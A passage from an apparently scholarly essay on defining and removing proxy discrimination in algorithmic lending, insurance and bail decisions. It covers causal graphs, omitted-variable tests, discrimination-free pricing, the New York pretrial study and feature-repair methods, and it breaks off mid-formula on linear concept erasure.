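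Discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data, also differ on which arrows are missing. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the census records that Weerts and colleagues had searched for proxies. One drew a direct arrow from sex to income and further paths through marital status and working hours. Another also drew the direct arrow from sex but found no directed path from race to income. The third could not determine the direction of any path from race or sex to income. Zanna and colleagues do not regard the three graphs as equally plausible, but an auditor who ran only the second algorithm might report that race has no effect on income.

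*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 299 heart-failure patients to compare four algorithms with a graph based on one expert's advice and the medical literature. The most successful algorithm recovered 10 of that graph's 27 links. In one discovered graph, the estimated direct effect of gender on death was +3.2 percentage points, compared with −6.9 in the expert's graph, but the estimates were so imprecise that the change of sign means little. The more important difference here is that all but one of the variables that carried gender's effect in the expert's graph became background causes in the discovered one. Under this definition, a variable that does not descend from A cannot be a proxy for A, so the choice of graph determines which variables an auditor can consider.

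*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that causal discovery algorithms often fail to return a single definite graph. One reason is that different graphs can imply the same pattern of associations, as A → B → C and A ← B → C do. The paper proposes retesting a fairness practice on neighbouring graphs. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, groups variables into clusters, works out which adjustments the partly known graph allows, and trains the model to reduce the worst unfairness across those adjustments.

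Partial knowledge of the causal graph is sometimes enough. Valério and colleagues also studied Florida court records, assuming only that race, age and sex are not effects of each other or of the other variables. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. Among white defendants predicted not to reoffend, 27% to 42%, depending on the classifier, would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black. Each figure varied by only a few percentage points across the different graphs. But this method and Chikahara's both assume that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones, which is implausible for court records. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* therefore provides tools for calculating how unfair a supposedly fair model becomes as such hidden influences grow stronger.

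Defenders of causal definitions can reply that other definitions also depend on judgements about what causes what, but leave them unstated. A causal graph states these judgements, so critics can dispute each arrow separately. Zanna and colleagues want auditors to record the assumptions that affect a finding and to report "unresolved" when reasonable graphs lead to different findings. Kareem and Çeliktaş would require lenders to publish the graph and its forbidden paths in advance, and to attach a digital fingerprint of the graph to every decision, so that a lender could not redraw it after a complaint.

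This is a good reply about the arrows, because evidence can sometimes settle which ones exist. For example, a researcher could follow people who move north and see whether their debts grow. But even with a complete and correct graph of the city, the bank would not know whether to label residence a proxy or a resolving variable. The two experts who drew the graph for Kareem and Çeliktaş also agreed less about which arrows were acceptable (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which existed (0.81).

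## Definitions based on why the feature predicts

Prince and Schwarcz judge whether a feature such as residence is a proxy by why it is useful. Under their definition, a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is proxy discrimination if its usefulness to the decision-maker derives "at least in part" from that disproportionate effect. This is capacity-induced use among the seven relations, in which the model relies on P because P carries information about A.

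The definition covers both deliberate and accidental cases. A lender who wants to avoid Black customers finds postcodes useful because they reveal race. A lender who only wants to avoid defaults may find them useful for the same reason, if race helps to predict default and the model is not given race directly. The second lender may not know why postcodes predict default.

### An insurer and a Facebook group

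Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the definition with a life insurer that lets an algorithm set its prices. Some variants of the BRCA genes greatly increase the risk of certain cancers, and a Facebook group campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for these variants. The algorithm finds that members of the Facebook group make more claims, so it charges them more.

Membership is almost certainly a proxy for genetic information, because people who join such a group are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer's model included applicants' genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims. But membership is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the people who pay more may be African American, because members would still make more claims than non-members of the same race. African Americans are still harmed, but that harm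 isn't why membership is useful to the insurer.

The same feature can therefore be associated with two protected attributes but be a proxy for only one. The definition also resolves the case of the rare marker, which no measure of capacity could. A test for the sickle-cell allele predicts the disease just as well within one race, so it is not a proxy for race. Membership of an ethnic club would be a proxy for ethnicity if it predicted default only because the ethnic group defaulted more often, since it would then predict nothing within the group.

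### Three reasons why a protected attribute predicts

A feature can borrow predictive power from A only if A has some. Prince and Schwarcz describe three ways in which it might.

In the first case, the attribute causes the outcome. People with a particular change in one gene, for example, will almost certainly develop Huntington's disease. An insurer's algorithm that is barred from using genetic tests would use other signs of the change instead, such as family history or visits to a support group's website.

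In the second case, the attribute stands in for a cause that is hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, but care is hard to measure, so a car insurer's model that isn't given drivers' sex will use other features as substitutes for it. Care may become easier to measure as more cars carry devices that record sudden braking.

In the third, the attribute stands in for something the company could measure but has not. An employer might have a good reason to hire tall people but no record of applicants' height. Sex predicts height, so an algorithm without data on sex might use applicants' viewing habits as a proxy for sex. If the employer recorded height, this proxy would not improve the algorithm's predictions.

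Prince and Schwarcz consider the first two kinds of proxy discrimination virtually inevitable if the law bans the use of the attribute and the algorithm has enough data. Extra data can end the third kind, but may make the other two worse by providing better substitutes for the banned attribute. All three can occur together. For example, women live longer than men partly because of hormones, partly because of social roles that are hard to measure, and partly because they smoke and drink less.

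Ending the third kind does not necessarily help the protected group. In the loan example, suppose that the extra risk of 0.05 for group A comes entirely from savings. In both parts of the city, 70% of group A and 20% of group B have little saved, and having little saved adds 0.10 to the risk of default:

True risk = 0.03 + 0.10 for living in the north + 0.10 for low savings

The average risks in the original table are unchanged. Once the bank records savings, knowing an applicant's group does not improve its predictions, so neither residence nor savings is even partly a proxy for group membership. But at the cut-off of 0.10, the bank now approves only southerners with good savings, who make up 6% of group A and 64% of group B. The ratio of the approval rates has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09, even though proxy discrimination in this sense has disappeared.

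### Postcodes, and the words "in part"

The legal scholar Hellman (2025) argues in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that Prince and Schwarcz's definition misses a central case. Her example is a bank whose algorithm was trained without data on race and uses postcodes to predict repayment. As a result, the bank disproportionately turns away Black and Latino borrowers. Many people would call the postcode a proxy for race. Hellman concludes that the definition excludes it because postcodes also reflect income and wealth, and so would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. She thinks that a theory of proxies depends on a theory of what discrimination is.

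Her objection assumes a stricter definition than theirs. She says they require a feature to predict the outcome only because of its link with A, but they wrote "at least in part". Under their definition, a postcode counts if some of its usefulness comes from race. Residence in the loan example qualifies, because 0.03 of the 0.13 difference between north and south comes from group membership.

This answers the objection only for banks whose models leave something for race to explain. In the version of the example with savings, residence would not be a proxy to any degree, although the bank approves a far smaller share of group A. Hellman's objection still applies there, because someone who objects to redlining would be unlikely to be satisfied that the bank also considered applicants' savings.

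The words "in part" also make the definition very broad. If A helps predict the outcome, then almost any feature with a slight link to A will be useful partly because of that link. Prince and Schwarcz do not say how large the part must be.

Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes how Sharma's employer measures a variable's power to predict default or early repayment, then measures it again within one demographic group. A variable that loses most of its power may be a proxy. Residence would lose about a quarter of its power, so it would pass the test. The brand of soap in the original example would lose all of its power, because it is unrelated to default within each group.

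### Fitting the model with and without the protected attribute

The usual way to measure the borrowed part is to fit the model twice. With P equal to 1 for the north and A equal to 1 for group A, the two models are

Without A: Ŷ = b₀ + bP

With A: Ŷ = β₀ + βP + γA

If the auditor fits both by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors, the weights on residence satisfy

b − β = γ × δ

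Here γ is the weight on group membership in the second model, and δ is the share of northerners who belong to group A minus the share of southerners who do. In the loan example b is 0.13, β is 0.10, γ is 0.05 and δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the difference is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The difference would be zero if group membership did not help predict default once the model included residence, or if residence were unrelated to group membership.

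Economists call this difference omitted-variable bias. Tschantz traces its use as a measure of proxies at least as far back as a US Federal Trade Commission report on whether credit scores in car insurance stood in for race or income.

Strictly, the comparison measures substitution, because it shows how much more the model relies on P when it lacks A. A direct test of capacity-induced use would train the algorithm on data in which P reveals A and on data in which it does not. Tschantz warns that the result can depend on how the auditor breaks the link, and the loan example gives three answers:

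- If the auditor shuffles residence at random among all the records, residence no longer predicts default at all. The model gives it no weight, so the whole 0.13 appears to come from its link with A.
- If the auditor shuffles the group labels instead, the blind model does not change, because it never received them. None of the 0.13 appears to come from the link.
- If the auditor reweights the records so that both groups are spread evenly across the city, the difference falls to 0.10, and 0.03 appears to come from the link.

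The third method is the most defensible because it keeps the default rate the same for each kind of applicant. The other two either also destroy the link between residence and default or leave the model's data unchanged.

### Correcting the predictions

A bank that kept the second model would use group membership openly, predicting a risk of 0.20 for a northerner in group A and 0.15 for one in group B. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a way to avoid this in 2011. The bank includes A when it fits the model, so that the weight on residence doesn't reflect its correlation with group membership. When it scores applicants, it enters the population average of A for everyone.

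Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich developed the same idea for insurance in 2022 under the name of discrimination-free pricing, in a form that suits any kind of model. A blind model's prediction for someone with features x is an average over the groups:

Blind prediction = Σ Pr(A = a | X = x) × E[Y | X = x, A = a]

The corrected prediction changes only the weights:

Corrected prediction = Σ Pr(A = a) × E[Y | X = x, A = a]

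E[Y | X = x, A = a] is the average outcome for people in group a with features x. The blind model weights these group averages by each group's share of the people with features x, so it uses the information the features carry about group membership. The corrected model weights them by each group's share of the whole population.

For northerners, the weights change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, so the prediction falls from 0.19 to 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175. For southerners, it rises from 0.06 to 0.075. The new predictions match the causal figures for moving everyone to the north or the south, because in this example group membership is the only common cause of residence and default. If family wealth also affected where people lived and whether they repaid, correcting for group membership alone would not give the causal effect of residence.

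At the cut-off of 0.10, the correction changes no decisions, so approval rates remain 20% and 80%. It would change decisions only if the cut-off lay in one of two narrow bands. At 0.18, the bank would approve everyone instead of only southerners, and at 0.07 it would approve nobody.

The result is very different for a feature that predicts only because it correlates with group membership. If the bank knows which soap applicants buy but not where they live, its blind model also approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B. When the model includes group membership, it gives soap no weight. The corrected prediction is 0.125 for everybody, so the bank refuses all applicants. The correction therefore removes all of the disparity due to soap but none of the equally large disparity due to residence.

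The corrected predictions can be wrong on average when a feature matters more for one group than for another. Suppose belonging to group A adds 0.10 to the risk in the north and nothing in the south. The overall default rate would be 14%, but the corrected predictions, 0.20 for the north and 0.05 for the south, average only 12.5%. An insurer with such a model would have to raise all its prices to cover its claims.

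### The New York pretrial study

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) tested the correction on real bail decisions. In the United States, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and many courts use an algorithm to predict the risk. In New York, the only legitimate concern in setting bail during the period studied was whether the defendant would return to court, so the paper's models predicted failure to appear.

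They started with all 1,460,462 cases that New York City's arraignment judges heard between November 2008 and November 2013. They kept the cases of non-Hispanic Black and white men that continued after the first hearing and in which the defendant was released before trial. This left 264,379 cases, 76% of them with Black defendants. Black defendants failed to appear in 16% of their cases and white defendants in 10%.

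The inputs resembled those of a widely used risk score that leaves out race. They were age, previous convictions, previous failures to appear, the type of charge, and average income in the county of arrest. All of them were correlated with race. Yang and Dobbie concluded that a model restricted to inputs uncorrelated with race would probably have no inputs left.

They then fitted the model with and without race. With race included, being Black added 3.5 percentage points to the predicted risk of failing to appear. Leaving race out changed most of the other weights only slightly. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.8 points instead of 2.6, and a drink-driving charge lowered it by 7.2 points instead of 6.4. Each previous failure to appear added about 2.4 points either way. The proxy part of these weights was much smaller than in an invented example earlier in the article,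 where leaving out race raised the weight on a criminal record from 54.1 to 70.7 points.

Finally, they compared four models by simulating what would happen if the city released the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. The third model is Pope and Sydnor's correction. The fourth takes its weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone.

| Model | Black share of those released, if the city releases 50% | Same, if it releases 70% | Failures to appear, if the city releases 50% | Same, if it releases 70% |
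|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 69.0% | 8.35% | 10.13% |
| Leaves out race | 69.5% | 71.8% | 8.38% | 10.20% |
| Fitted with race, then averaged | 70.4% | 72.2% | 8.40% | 10.23% |
| Fitted on white defendants | 70.3% | 71.8% | 8.42% | 10.29% |

Removing the proxy effects reduced accuracy very little. Yang and Dobbie estimated that if the whole city released half of all defendants, it would free about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years with the corrected model than with one that only left out race, and there would be 76 more failures to appear.

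The correction also removed only a small part of the disparity. At a release rate of 50%, the shares in the table imply that the model without race would release about 46% of Black defendants and 63% of white defendants. After the correction, it would release about 46% and 61%. Leaving out race had already cut the gap from 33 percentage points to 17, and the correction reduced it to 15. If the city released 90% of defendants, the correction would make almost no difference.

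The fourth model shows that the choice of baseline matters. A property charge raised the risk of failing to appear by 2.6 points among white defendants but lowered it by 1.3 points in the whole sample. Yang and Dobbie suggest using white defendants as the baseline because discrimination is less likely to have distorted their criminal records. But at a release rate of 70%, the fourth model did not release a larger share of Black defendants than the model that left out race.

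All the models were trained on data from defendants whom judges had released, who may differ from those the judges detained. Lenders have a similar problem because they see repayments only from applicants they approved. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) develops methods for this situation. It also changes what is removed from the inputs, targeting differences between white and Black defendants with the same underlying potential for misconduct.

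The correction also does not repair biased records. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, previous convictions will overstate their risk. Yang and Dobbie say that their method does not directly address such errors.

### Precise, but narrow in what it removes

Of the definitions considered so far, this one comes closest to what Tschantz thought impossible. Under it, the proxy part of a prediction has an exact size, and a simple procedure can remove that part. The finished model does not need an applicant's group membership as an input.

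It also avoids part of his objection that the definition is too broad. In the New York data, adding race to the model changed the weights on nearly all the inputs, so nearly all of them were proxies "in part". The correction keeps every input and adjusts its weight, usually by very little, whereas forbidding proxies would disallow almost all classification. A definition this broad can still permit almost every model if the remedy for each feature is proportionate to the extent to which it acts as a proxy.

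However, the remedy may accomplish little. It left most of the gap in New York and all of it in the loan example. Defenders of the definition think this outcome is right, for two different reasons.

Prince and Schwarcz start from the purpose of banning a predictive attribute. Legislators who forbid insurers to use genetic tests know that the tests predict claims and want to protect people with bad results anyway. A model that identifies those people by their membership in a Facebook group produces the outcome the ban was meant to prevent. A disparity that would exist even if the attribute predicted nothing does not defeat the ban's purpose in this way, and disparate impact law can deal with it separately.

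Yang and Dobbie instead appeal to equal treatment. They want two defendants who differ only in race to receive the same prediction, and they don't want race to affect the weights on other inputs. They do not aim to release equal shares of each group, and they point out that US law does not treat every racial disparity as illegal.

Both reasons explain where the definition draws the line, so it is not artificial in the sense of being arbitrary. It also gives sensible answers about the Facebook group and the sickle-cell test. But it treats postcode, the most familiar proxy, as only a partial proxy, and sometimes as none at all. People who complain that a bank uses postcodes to sort applicants by race usually object to the approval rates of 20% and 80%, not to 0.03 of predicted risk. Tschantz is right to that extent, because the definition captures one of the concerns behind the phrase "proxy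 discrimination" but leaves out another.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, raises the deeper objection that removing the proxy effects of race assumes race is separable from features such as ancestry, language and residence, which officials have historically used to decide people's race. If those features partly make up race, then the weight on residence "with race held fixed" still includes part of race, and calling the result colour-blind is misleading. The formula for omitted-variable bias still holds, since it applies to any recorded label, but the objection weakens the claim that the remaining 0.10 has nothing to do with race.

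### When the weights are unstable

The test compares the weight on P in two models, so it works only if the weights are meaningful. Many learning algorithms penalise large weights to prevent a model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and lasso regression penalises the sum of their absolute values.

Tschantz considers two features, X₁ and X₂, that both always equal Y. Ridge regression with a very small penalty gives either feature a weight of about 1 when it is used alone, but gives each about 0.5 when both are used, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. An auditor who starts with X₁ and then adds X₂ sees the weight on X₁ halve and concludes that X₁ was a proxy for X₂. An auditor who starts with X₂ reaches the opposite conclusion. Under lasso regression, every split that adds up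 to 1 has the same penalty, so the algorithm may give all the weight to either feature.

This can produce false alarms in ordinary cases. In the version of the loan example where group membership, A, has no effect on default, ordinary least squares gives residence a weight of 0.10 with or without A, so the auditor correctly finds no proxy part. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights gives residence 0.083 without A. With A, it gives residence 0.078 and A 0.011. The auditor would report a small proxy effect that comes entirely from the penalty.

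An auditor can avoid this by using an unpenalised regression for the test, even if the company's own model has a penalty. The test then measures whether the feature gets predictive power from its association with A in the data. It does not measure how much the company's model uses that association, and the two can differ considerably if the model is complicated.

### Data on the protected attribute

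Both the test and the correction require data on A during training. Prince and Schwarcz list several objections to collecting it. A company that learned how well a banned attribute predicts its profits might be tempted to discriminate deliberately. People might find it demeaning to have an insurer measure how much their race affects their value as customers. If a government made the correction compulsory, opponents could argue in court that it was forcing companies to classify people by race.

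Often the data do not exist. US rules generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race, except for mortgages, so auditors estimate it. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of a surname with that of a neighbourhood:

Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means the auditor divides the results by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the loan example, suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group A. For someone with that surname, the probability of belonging to group A is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%, if they live in the north and 10% if they live in the south.

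*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that when auditors put such estimates into a regression as though they were facts, the estimated disparities shift towards the majority group, even if the group estimates are right for most people. This happens because each estimated group contains some people from other groups, so the weight on it becomes a mixture of the true effects.

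The loss can be large. Suppose the bank's auditor has the wrong group for a random 20% of applicants. When the auditor adds the estimated group to the model, the weight on residence falls from 0.13 to 0.122, instead of the 0.10 it would reach with the correct groups. The test detects about a quarter of the actual proxy effect.

In practice, errors in estimated race are not random. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, to car-insurance premiums in each postcode. The errors varied with the area's racial make-up and economic conditions, and they remained correlated with the part of the premium that the other variables did not explain. Using estimated race could therefore exaggerate or hide a disparity.

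The problem is worse for postcodes, as it was with Sharma's test, because the auditor uses them to estimate each person's group. If the auditor assigns everyone to their more likely group, all the northerners with the surname above go into group A and all the southerners with it go into group B. Among these people, estimated group and residence are the same variable, so no regression can separate their effects.

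### Tests for insurers in Colorado and New York

These problems matter most in insurance, where US regulators have taken up such tests. State insurance law generally did not allow disparate impact claims when Prince and Schwarcz wrote in 2020, so whether anyone had a claim could depend on whether the insurer had used a proxy.

According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Colorado and New York now require companies to demonstrate that their pricing systems do not discriminate against protected groups. Colorado's rules come under a state law, SB21-169, and New York's are in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which explains what the regulator expects of insurers. Xin and colleagues still described Colorado's testing framework as a draft in 2026. They also report that several of the new insurance frameworks would let companies infer customers' race by accepted statistical methods such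 as BISG.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* matches the statistics in the two states' documents to two criteria that the documents do not name. The first, conditional demographic parity, requires that customers with the same legitimate risk factors pay the same on average, whatever their group. The second, the omitted-variable test, checks whether the weight on a rating factor changes when the protected attribute is added to the regression.

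The paper found that auditors usually judge that shift by wrongly treating the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. The errors in the two weights tend to move together, so the standard formula overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them. In quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the standard formula flagged no company for proxy discrimination. The corrected formula found a statistically significant shift at all 34, and at 16 of them the shift also exceeded the paper's size threshold. The data covered postcodes instead of individual customers and used estimated protected attributes, so the paper presents the results as an illustration and not as a verdict on any insurer.

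They also recommend that auditors stop treating the absence of a significant shift as proof of fairness, since a small sample may not reveal one. In their protocol, a company passes only if the data show that any shift lies within a tolerance fixed in advance. If the data cannot show whether it does, the result is "insufficient information".

Another difficulty is that these audits examine prices, whereas the test in the loan example used defaults. Whatever a borrower's group, the bank's blind model predicts 0.06, plus 0.13 if the borrower lives in the north. An auditor who regresses those predictions on residence gets a weight of 0.13. Adding group membership leaves that weight unchanged and gives group membership a weight of zero, because residence already explains the predictions completely. If the auditor accepts residence as a legitimate factor, the model passes both tests. An auditor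 can detect the 0.03 only by also knowing which borrowers defaulted or, in insurance, which customers made claims.

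## What is lost when proxy information is removed

Tschantz claimed that to eliminate proxy discrimination, as people ordinarily understand it, researchers would have to "disallow almost all classification". Whether he is right depends on how it is eliminated. A regulator could tell banks to drop every feature associated with the protected attribute A. It could instead tell them to transform their features until, taken together, they reveal nothing about A. Or it could require only that the decision be independent of A, meaning that banks approve the same share of each group.

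### Three policies in the loan example

When residence is the only feature, none of the three policies lets the bank use it to distinguish between applicants. If the bank drops residence, everyone scores 0.125. Suppose instead that it keeps residence but its decisions must be independent of A. If it approves a share n of northerners and a share s of southerners, it approves 0.8n + 0.2s of group A and 0.2n + 0.8s of group B. These are equal only if n = s, so the bank must approve northerners and southerners at the same rate. By the same algebra, any transformed version of residence that reveals nothing about A also cannot distinguish north from south.

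The bank could do a little better if it looked at each applicant's group. It could approve half of each group by accepting all of group A's southerners, 37.5% of group A's northerners, and 62.5% of group B's southerners. About 105 of every 1,000 loans would then default, compared with 125 if it chose applicants at random. But deciding partly by group is open disparate treatment, which blindness was meant to prevent.

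Now suppose the bank also has applicants' repayment records. Half of each group has a good record, wherever they live. A good record lowers the risk of default by 0.03 and a bad one raises it by 0.03. At the cut-off of 0.10, classification becomes possible again:

| What the bank uses | Group A approved | Group B approved | Defaults per 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence and repayment record | 20% | 80% | 60 |
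| Repayment record only | 50% | 50% | 95 |
| Nothing (a random half of applicants) | 50% | 50% | 125 |

The bank makes the same number of loans in each case. Without residence data, it has 35 more defaults per 1,000 loans, but it still does better than chance. All three policies allow the model that uses only the repayment record.

The policies give different results when there are more features. Dropping every associated feature loses the most information in practice. Yang and Dobbie doubted that any of their New York inputs could be kept under such a rule, so Tschantz's claim is nearly true here. The policy also fails to remove features that reveal A only in combination, as in the XOR example.

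Transforming the features avoids both problems, since it can keep part of a feature and it considers all of them jointly. It also guarantees something about every later decision. A decision that approves the groups at different rates is itself a way of guessing someone's group. In the loan example, guessing "group B" for everyone approved and "group A" for everyone refused is right 80% of the time. In general, if the approval rates differ by a gap g, this guess has a balanced accuracy, meaning its average accuracy across the two groups, of

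(1 + g) / 2

If no classifier can predict the group from the transformed features with a balanced accuracy above 52.5%, the rates of positive decisions based on those features can differ between the two groups by at most 5 percentage points. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves a tight bound of this kind.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) uses the same link to certify data under the four-fifths rule. A decision that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group fails the rule only if it selects at least 50% of the other group. That gap of 10 points would make it possible to predict group membership from the decision with a balanced accuracy of at least 55%. If no classifier can predict group membership from the data that accurately, no decision based on the data that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group can fail the rule. The certificate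 is weak for decisions that select few people. If an employer hires 4% of the disadvantaged group and 5% of the other, the gap is one point and the balanced accuracy is only 50.5%, which an auditor could easily miss.

Requiring independent decisions restricts the features least. The bank may still rely on residence, as long as approval rates are equal across groups.

### What independence costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a yes-or-no prediction is independent of the protected attribute A, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome is "yes". The bound holds whatever algorithm produced the prediction.

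To prove this, let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' base rates, e₀ and e₁ their error rates, and q the share of people for whom the model predicts "yes". Independence means q is the same in both groups.

1. In the first group, the true share of "yes" is p₀ but the model predicts q. Each wrong prediction can account for only one person's worth of this difference, so e₀ ≥ |p₀ − q|.
2. In the second group, e₁ ≥ |p₁ − q| for the same reason.
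3. Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of q cannot be shorter than going directly, so |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

Therefore e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

Suppose 40% of one group and 10% of another will default, and a model has to predict default for the same share of each group. The two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 0.30, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group if the model has perfect information about who will default.

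| Share predicted to default | Errors in the higher-risk group | Errors in the lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 0 |
| 25% | 150 | 150 |
| 40% | 0 | 300 |
| Nobody | 400 | 100 |

The first three rows reach the lower limit of 300 errors, while the last row, which treats everyone alike, has 500. Independence therefore forces even a model with perfect information to make 300 errors, but the model still avoids 200 of the errors it would make by treating everyone alike. Independence prevents useful prediction only in the extreme case where A determines the outcome. The base rates then differ by 1, and a prediction that is independent of A carries no information about the outcome.

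The unavoidable error is smaller when base rates differ less or when the requirement is only partial. If the regulator allows the shares predicted to default to differ by 0.10, the limit falls from 0.30 to 0.20 by the same argument.

The bound gives the groups equal weight, whatever their size, so a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a minority. If the lower-risk group made up only 10% of the population, the model in the third row would misclassify 3% of the population, all of them safe borrowers from the minority whom the bank refused.

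The bound can also understate what is lost. In the loan example, nobody's risk is near 50%, so the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is that everyone will repay. That prediction is already independent of A, and its error rates, 0.18 and 0.07, add up to 0.25, far more than the required 0.11. Requiring independence therefore adds no errors here. But a bank cares which applicants are riskier, and requiring independence made it harder to tell, raising defaults from 60 to 95 per 1,000 loans.

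### Equal outcomes are not the absence of proxies

Many people would not say that making decisions independent of group membership removes proxies. The requirement concerns only what Tschantz calls bottom-line impact, and a model can meet it while using a proxy or fail it without using one. The bank that approves keen southerners and reluctant northerners meets it, although residence affects every decision. A model that predicted perfectly who would default would fail it whenever the groups' default rates differed.

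*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) therefore considers alternatives that allow perfect predictions. One of them, equalised odds, requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. This makes the prediction independent of A among people with the same outcome, rather than among everyone.

When base rates differ, a useful prediction cannot be independent in both senses. In the second row of the table, the model predicts default for 25% of each group. That covers all 100 defaulters in the lower-risk group but only 250 of the 400 in the higher-risk group. Among defaulters, the prediction therefore contains information about group membership, unlike the perfect model's prediction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same holds for transformed features. If they are independent of A but still help predict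 an outcome associated with A, they must contain information about A among people with the same outcome.

Removing all information about A across the whole population usually creates some among people with the same outcome. The methods from earlier sections, such as discrimination-free pricing, repairs to a model's internal computation and causal corrections, avoid this conflict by removing less information, but they can leave large gaps in approval rates.

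### Adjusting features one at a time

The simplest way to transform a feature is to residualise it, which means subtracting the part that A predicts. With two groups, the analyst subtracts each group's average. Let residence be 1 for the north and 0 for the south, so that its average is 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| South | −0.8 | −0.2 |

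Both groups now average zero, and the residual is uncorrelated with A. But each of the four values occurs in only one group, so the residual identifies group membership with certainty, whereas residence did so only 80% of the time. A decision tree could predict group membership perfectly from the residual, even though a linear regression would find no relationship.

He and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. They worked with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts an image. The outcome was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the image showed a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Residualising the embeddings made the tube easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.14, depending on which model produced the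 embeddings.

Feldman and colleagues' repair equalises a feature's whole distribution instead of just its average. For a numerical feature such as debt, it has three steps:

1. Find the applicant's rank within their own group, for example, more debt than 70% of the group.
2. Look up the debt at that rank in each group, say $18,000 in group A and $8,000 in group B.
3. Replace the applicant's debt with the median of these values, here $13,000.

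Afterwards, debt has the same distribution in both groups, so it can't be used on its own to predict A, but people who had more debt than others in their group still do. The analyst can also repair the data only partially, giving up some fairness for accuracy. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) found that a randomised form of partial repair led to smaller prediction errors than moving every value part of the way.

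The repair handles each feature separately, so it can miss what features reveal together. Suppose that people with high debts have high rents in group A but low rents in group B. Repairing both features would leave this difference in place, and a model could use it to tell the groups apart. Another drawback is that the repair requires knowing each applicant's group. Two people with the same debt receive different repaired values if they belong to different groups. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach resembles selection practices that have attracted legal scrutiny.

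### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to hide A in all the features at once. It trains three models together. An encoder transforms the features, a predictor estimates the outcome from the transformed features, and an adversary tries to guess A from them. The encoder's training minimises

(the predictor's loss) − λ × (the adversary's loss)

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding A. Training alternates between improving the adversary and improving the encoder, ideally until the adversary does no better than chance. After training, the encoder does not need data on anyone's group.

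Even when an adversary does no better than chance, the encoder may have kept the information in a form that this particular adversary cannot detect. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *TEMPER* with face recognition embeddings. In one version of their method, the classifier used in training guessed gender with a balanced accuracy of at most 51.8%, but a new neural network trained after the encoder was finished reached at least 62.2%. By the formula above, a decision based on those embeddings could have a gap of 24 points between men and women, compared with less than 4 if the first classifier had been the best possible.

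*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same failure with a much simpler test. A logistic regression recovered considerable information about attributes that adversarial training was supposed to suppress. Elazar and Goldberg had already found this in text models in 2018, so the failure isn't limited to one recent system.

Öztürk and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the classifier on embeddings from earlier steps, so that the encoder could not move the information around instead of removing it. They then tested the result with four kinds of new classifier. When the best of these predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of at most 52.5%, the system still recognised 82.4% of matching faces, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method.

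Face recognition also shows that complete removal is sometimes impossible. An embedding that identified everyone with certainty would also determine their gender, so it could not be independent of gender. An imperfect system can still come close to hiding gender.

Öztürk and colleagues compared methods for removing gender from embeddings with simply discarding part of each embedding, which requires no data on gender. Discarding was nearly always at least as good as four of the earlier methods at leakage levels from about 55% to 91%. Much of what looked like targeted removal of gender may therefore have been a general loss of information.

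### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure replaces the contest between models with a formula. The best-known version is LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure. It makes the average embedding the same in both groups while changing the embeddings as little as possible. If x is an embedding, μ the average embedding and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the embeddings vary together, the erased embedding is

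x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

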